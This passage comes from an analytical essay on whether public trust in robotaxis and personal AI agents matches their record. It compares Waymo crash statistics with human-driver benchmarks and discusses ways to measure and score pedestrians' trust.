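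Both experiments predate the current generation of chatbots, and the sales calls left little room for conversation. The penalty may be smaller now that so many people use chatbots, if experience with AI reduces it. Presentation still matters with newer systems, as Dreyfuss and Raux found when they gave an AI a name and made it appear to type.

### Other people's agents

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026 to compete with Meta's Muse. *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* (CBS News) reports that they can schedule meetings and arrange travel. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) adds that they can send email and make purchases through accounts their users connect, and that they are now available to subscribers paying $20 a month. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026) quotes Meta's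 chief executive as saying that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts within a month and a half. Everyone who receives a message from one of these agents is, like a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot, dealing with a machine that somebody else chose.

Often a person is also involved. OpenAI describes a dot as "an extension of you", and *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats the company's example of a tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it. If the amount had been wrong, the publication's accounts department could have blamed the software, the tester's instructions or his careless checking. Each explanation would justify a different expectation of the next invoice.

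When a software agent sends a message from its user's own account, a recipient who has dealt with the user for years may trust the software as much as she trusts him, though it has not earned that trust. This reverses the hidden-driver study, because the recipient expects a person and gets a machine. Disclosure would prevent this mistake only if it also showed how much the user had checked, since "Sent by an assistant" could describe both a message he read twice and one he never saw.

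The agent's purpose matters more here than on the street. A pedestrian and a car's passenger both want the car not to hit her, so she has reason to trust a more capable car more. A buyer and a seller want different prices, so a more capable buyer's agent may be worse for the seller. The seller therefore has even more reason than the pedestrian to vary her trust by task. She can sensibly trust the agent to keep an appointment while doubting its claim that another shop has made a lower offer.

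Generalising from one agent to another is also harder. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Dots ran on one model, GPT-6 Astra, at launch. If one dot misreads a date, that is therefore some evidence about every dot, as one robotaxi's mistake is evidence about its fleet. But a rude refusal may reflect only one user's instructions. Bonifacic's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (2026) reports that users will soon be able to run several dots at once, so even two agents with the same owner may be working to different instructions.

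The 2019 experiments measured purchases and cooperation, so they do not show how well people predict an agent or how one agent's error changes what they expect of the next agent. An email experiment could test both. Researchers would send recipients a series of accurate messages about a shared task, tell a random half that an agent was involved, and then send one message with a wrong date. They could count how many recipients checked the next message when it came from the same person, from another user's copy of the same agent, or from a rival company's agent. Comparing these counts would show how far recipients blamed the owner, the software or agents in general.

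## Measuring whether public trust fits the machines' record

To judge whether people trust a machine too much or too little, researchers need to measure both what people expect it to do and what it does. Robotaxis have a fuller public record than delivery robots or software agents, because American regulators make operators report crashes and Waymo publishes its mileage. But that record is mostly about collisions, and a pedestrian at the kerb wants to know whether the car will stop.

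### The crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in and around five American cities. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The company counted seven injury crashes with pedestrians and nine with cyclists, and estimates that human drivers would have had 93 and 65. Waymo's counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

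The human benchmark comes from police reports in the same counties and covers only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the cars used, which excludes freeways. Waymo's researchers weight it towards the districts where the cars drive most, since busy areas have more crashes. They also raise the injury figures to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used the same method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which covers the first 56.7 million miles.

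The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has also compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They found 64 Waymo crashes that met or might have met this standard over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

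| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars, Waymo's count | Human drivers, Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's cars, Teoh and colleagues | Human drivers, Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| All areas studied | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Both sources put the overall reduction in injury crashes at just over 80%, but their human benchmarks differ. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is five times the 1.27 used by Teoh and colleagues. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from Waymo's weighting towards busy streets and from the wider urban area that Teoh and colleagues used. The weighting is sensible, but it makes the size of Waymo's advantage depend partly on how its researchers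 model the city.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, when human drivers would have had about four with pedestrians and two or three with cyclists. These counts are too small to settle whether the cars are safer for either group. Waymo's longer record of 271.3 million miles allows a rough comparison. At the human rates that Teoh and colleagues calculated, that distance would produce about 23 crashes with pedestrians and 14 with cyclists. Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes are clearly fewer than 23, but its nine cyclist crashes could be fewer than 14 by chance. The human rates come from whole urban areas and omit unreported crashes, so they are probably too low for the streets where Waymo drives. Even against these low rates, the evidence still suggests that the cars injure fewer pedestrians, but whether it shows the same for cyclists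 depends on the benchmark.

Other limits apply to both analyses:

- Human drivers in the institute's data were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. They would have had only about six over Waymo's whole distance, which is too few for a reliable comparison, and Waymo does not publish one.
- Waymo pools every version of its software, so its totals cannot show whether the cars became safer or more dangerous after a particular update.
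- Of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's sample, 31 were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity between the crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles. This matters less to a pedestrian, who is just as exposed whether or not anyone is in the car.
- Few operators publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable rates for the rest. Jang got round this by comparing the types of crash in reports from every American operator, but the mix of crashes does not show how often they happen.

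### Why crash rates do not tell a pedestrian whether the car will yield

Dangerous and unexpected driving doesn't appear in a crash rate unless somebody is hurt. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymos breaking the law around school buses, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). Fitzgerald (2026), in *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, makes the same point about cars that park in cycle lanes or block emergency vehicles.

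The CNN investigation that Maxwell summarised covered hundreds of incidents, drawn from government and police records, lawsuits, complaints and videos. City leaders in Austin said that Waymos had obstructed emergency crews, including during the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. In San Francisco, many cars froze during a power cut. Pedestrians and cyclists also reported close calls. Together, these incidents are few among millions of rides, but they cluster in recognisable situations, which an average over all rides does not show.

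Crash rates also depend on how careful pedestrians are. Suppose a Waymo meets someone waiting to cross once every ten miles and fails to yield one time in a hundred. Over the recorded mileage, Waymos would have failed to yield about 270,000 times. There could still have been only seven injuries if people waited or stepped back in all but one case in 39,000. There could also have been seven injuries if the cars failed to yield only once in a million times. A pedestrian who treats the crash rate as the chance that a car won't stop for her may therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands.

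There is little direct evidence on yielding. In a single week, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos that did not stop for him at a marked crossing (Ionescu 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*). Ionescu does not give the number that did stop, so we can't calculate a failure rate, and the test came before the changes in Waymo's driving style that newspapers reported in 2025.

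Fowler's method may also have affected the result. He took one step off the kerb and stopped to see what the car would do. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* reports Waymo's explanation that its cars look for signs that a person means to cross, including forward motion, and may not stop if the cars beside them don't. Pausing to check whether a car will yield can therefore make it less likely to stop. A bolder pedestrian at the same crossing would see more cars stop, so the two could give different but accurate accounts. Fowler objected that California law requires cars to stop for anyone on a crossing, whatever the software predicts.

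Whether trust fits the record also depends on what the car's sensors can detect. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica stepped into the road from behind an SUV and was hit by a Waymo. According to the company's account in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the car detected the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the collision, which caused minor injuries. Braking removed nearly nine-tenths of the car's kinetic energy, which probably made the injuries much less serious. An average over all streets does not show how much more often such collisions happen beside parked vehicles.

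### Measuring what people expect

Researchers have measured people's side of the match in several ways, and the results often disagree.

| Measure | What it captures | Difficulty in comparing it with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | A general attitude | A score of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any rate of yielding |
| Stated probability | A forecast for a particular car and place | People round their answers, and 99% and 99.9% feel much the same |
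| Crossing | A decision | Hurry and fear of injury affect it as well as belief |
| Gaze | Attention | A long look can mean doubt, curiosity or an attempt to read a display |

Questionnaires are the most common method, but they often ask about things that do not concern bystanders. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), an average of nearly half the participants expressed trust in AVs. Trust was highest in the cars' ability to keep to their lane (66%), which matters more to passengers and drivers than to someone crossing the road. Participants were less positive about crossing in front of an AV. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* adds that many questionnaires mix questions about trust as an attitude with questions about the intention to act on it.

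Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, reviewed the methods researchers use to measure machine operators' trust. They follow a model of a six-part process that includes trust, the person's general readiness to trust, and the risk she perceives. Their comparison lists no measure for perceived risk, which the experimental situation normally sets. This is a serious omission for pedestrians, because Ye and colleagues found that trust in automated trucks affected the traffic gaps people accepted only through perceived risk.

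A more specific question helps. In the field study reported in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), pedestrians at a crosswalk rated how confident they had been that the vehicle would stop and yield to them, on a seven-step scale from "no confidence" to "total confidence". The question concerns the right event, but a person who means 95% and one who means 99.9% might both choose "a lot of confidence", even though in the crosswalk game the first should wait and the second should go.

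Behaviour does not reliably reveal beliefs either. Ye and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pedestrians who recognised a vehicle as automated reported more trust in it, yet were generally less willing to cross in front of it. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, some people crossed boldly only because a human operator could stop the car. The failure trials also showed that trust ratings can recover while behaviour may not.

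Some studies find closer agreement between trust and behaviour. *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020) reports that, in a 2019 experiment by Jayaraman and colleagues, trust correlated strongly with pedestrians' gaze, their distance from a collision and the time they spent jaywalking. Research on people who use machines is also divided. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study in which ratings and behaviour matched well and two in which they diverged, including one where people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how they used it. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, trust and reliance generally rise together, but the strength of the link varies widely.

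These measures can disagree without one being right and the others wrong. *Trust in automated vehicles* treats validity, meaning whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, as the main criterion for choosing one. The stated probability is the best fit for calibration because researchers can compare it directly with how often cars yield. Crossing behaviour shows who is in danger, but only when someone crosses. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes that behaviour may be impossible to observe without an interaction. For example, a person who avoids streets with robotaxis never appears on a researcher's video.

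### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better:

B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, o is the outcome and N is the number of forecasts. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that a company's cars yield 99% of the time when they have a clear view of the pedestrian and 80% of the time when something blocks it, and that the two situations are equally common. Ana says there is a 90% chance that a car will yield in either situation. Ben says 99% when the view is clear and 80% when it is blocked. In the long run, they score as follows:

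| | Clear view | Blocked view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (90% and 90%) | 0.018 | 0.170 | 0.094 |
| Ben (99% and 80%) | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.085 |

The cars yield 89.5% of the time overall, so Ana is almost exactly right on average. She would appear well calibrated in a survey if people were asked only how often the cars yield. But she cannot tell a safe crossing from an unsafe one, which Lee and See call poor resolution. Ben can, and that accounts for nearly all of the difference between their scores.

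The difference is small because chance determines most of the score. Even a perfect forecaster can't know which one in five of the blocked-view cars will fail to yield. A researcher would need to watch about 160 encounters before the gap between Ana and Ben was twice its standard error, so a study with ten crossings per person could not distinguish two such individuals.

Ben may also cross very rarely, even though his forecasts are perfect. In the crosswalk game, crossing at once is worth two units more than waiting, and a collision loses 1,000. If every failure to yield led to a collision, crossing would make sense only when the chance of the car yielding was above 99.8%, and his forecasts never get that high. A researcher who measured trust by how often he crosses would conclude that he undertrusts the cars, when he is just unwilling to risk his life to save a few seconds.

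But a pedestrian who has stepped out can often step back. If only one failure to yield in fifty led to a collision and the rest were no worse for her than waiting, the same calculation would put the threshold at about 91%. Ben would then step out when the view was clear and wait when it was blocked, while Ana would wait every time and lose time at the safe crossings. If the threshold were 85%, Ana would step out every time, including in front of the cars that fail to yield one time in five. Her average is equally accurate in both cases, but she makes the wrong decision at half of the crossings either way.

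The Brier score is poor at detecting small errors near certainty, which may be the most dangerous ones. If cars yield 99% of the time and a pedestrian estimates 99.9%, her score is less than 1% worse than a perfect forecaster's, but her estimate is above the 99.8% threshold, so she would step out. Her logarithmic score would be about 25% worse, because that score heavily penalises people for being almost certain and wrong. Studies of overtrust would benefit from reporting both.

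### What fifty good encounters can show

One person's experience is too limited to establish that a car is highly reliable. If nothing has gone wrong in n encounters, the highest failure rate that she can't exclude with 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from asking which failure rate p would still give a 5% chance of no failures at all:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

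After 50 uneventful encounters with self-driving cars, a pedestrian can be 95% confident only that they fail to yield less than about 6% of the time. The cars are probably far better than that, but her experience could look the same if one in twenty failed to yield.

The crosswalk game requires ruling out a failure rate above 0.2%. To do that, she would need about 1,500 encounters without a failure, which would take two years at two a day. The rule also assumes that the encounters are alike and that the software does not change. If only five of her 50 encounters involved a blocked view, those five cannot rule out a 45% failure rate when the view is blocked.

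Companies face the same problem when they test for rare disasters. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) notes that demonstrating a tolerable accident rate would take more accident-free driving than is commonly considered affordable. But a company can pool the experience of thousands of cars. A city's residents could do the same if somebody collected reports of all their encounters, including the successful ones, because complaints alone don't show how many encounters took place.

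### Ways to improve the match

Researchers have tested some of the obvious remedies for mismatched trust, but mostly to see whether they raise trust or comfort. Higher trust is an improvement only for people who trusted the machines less than their record warranted.

**Consistent movement.** Experiments have tested parts of this remedy. People recognise gentle, early braking sooner than late braking, and some participants in a study by Luo and colleagues took a hesitating car for a faulty one. So movement affects understanding, but neither experiment scored people's forecasts over many encounters. Cars could also yield consistently. If a car stopped for everyone on a crossing, residents could learn its rule quickly. They cannot see the rule when a car weighs their intentions and the speed of nearby vehicles. But a car that stopped for everyone would stop more often for people who are only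 standing there. Nobody appears to have compared the two policies.

Truthful displays are the most thoroughly tested remedy, although the tests have limits. The projected paths that Yue and colleagues tested and the early signals in De Clercq's experiment both made people more confident in vehicles that were going to yield, which brought trust closer to performance. Some people who saw the paths expected their confidence to grow with familiarity. However, the false signal in Leeds drew a third of the analysed participants into the road. A display can therefore improve people's forecasts in ordinary encounters and still make a rare failure more dangerous. To measure both effects, researchers would have to collect forecasts for cars that yield and cars that don't, and include occasional false signals.

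Nobody appears to have tested how notice of software changes affects bystanders' trust. The closest evidence comes from the German motorway experiment, in which people who had learned in advance what might cause a malfunction trusted the car about as much after one as before. These were only 12 people, all users of the car rather than bystanders.

A notice that a machine has been changed can mislead people if the change doesn't work. Waymo said that by mid-November 2025 it had finished installing an update to stop its cars from passing school buses. A year later, according to Claims Journal, the American road safety regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the recorded incidents had happened after that date. Parents who believed the announcement would have trusted the cars more than they should have. It would be more useful to announce what had changed and then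 report, some months later, how the cars had behaved since.

Crash reports are already public in the United States, but no experiment appears to have tested whether reading them improves people's forecasts. The nearest evidence comes from experiments by Longoni and colleagues, in which participants stopped over-generalising when they learned that algorithms differed. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whom Waymo quotes, expects the company's openness to "foster public trust", but that would be good only where the record justifies more trust.

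The reports also have gaps. Operators write the descriptions, and Jang found that at least 18 of 241 descriptions of injury crashes omitted the injury that the operator had recorded elsewhere on the form. An AI model that classified crashes from the descriptions identified only seven of the 26 in which, judging by the points of contact, the automated vehicle had struck the other party. Since June 2025, operators have not had to report many minor incidents, a change that makes comparison with human drivers easier but removes some of the events closest to near misses.

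Teoh and colleagues want operators to report mileage by month, place and type of operation. With those figures, outsiders could check whether crashes changed after an update. Pedestrians would learn more from the share of people waiting at crossings to whom the cars yielded, broken down by whether the view was clear. Nobody publishes that figure yet, but the cars' sensors could probably supply the data.

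Researchers have tested whether meeting autonomous vehicles (AVs) in a controlled setting changes people's views, though a change does not necessarily make those views accurate. In *How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), participants answered the same eight questions before and after virtual crossings. Some AVs negotiated with them, while others drove past in a platoon without stopping, and signals of different colours marked the two kinds. Including cars that do not stop is a strength, because people can learn when to wait as well as when to go.

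The Leeds experiment offers some evidence that practice with failures makes people more careful. Far fewer people were on the road at the second false signal than at the first, but both came within one session, so it is unclear how long the caution would last. Demonstrations in which every car behaves perfectly could make people less careful. Twenty faultless crossings cannot rule out a failure rate of 14%, yet a pedestrian with a fixed learning rate of 0.5 would be almost certain afterward that the cars always stop.
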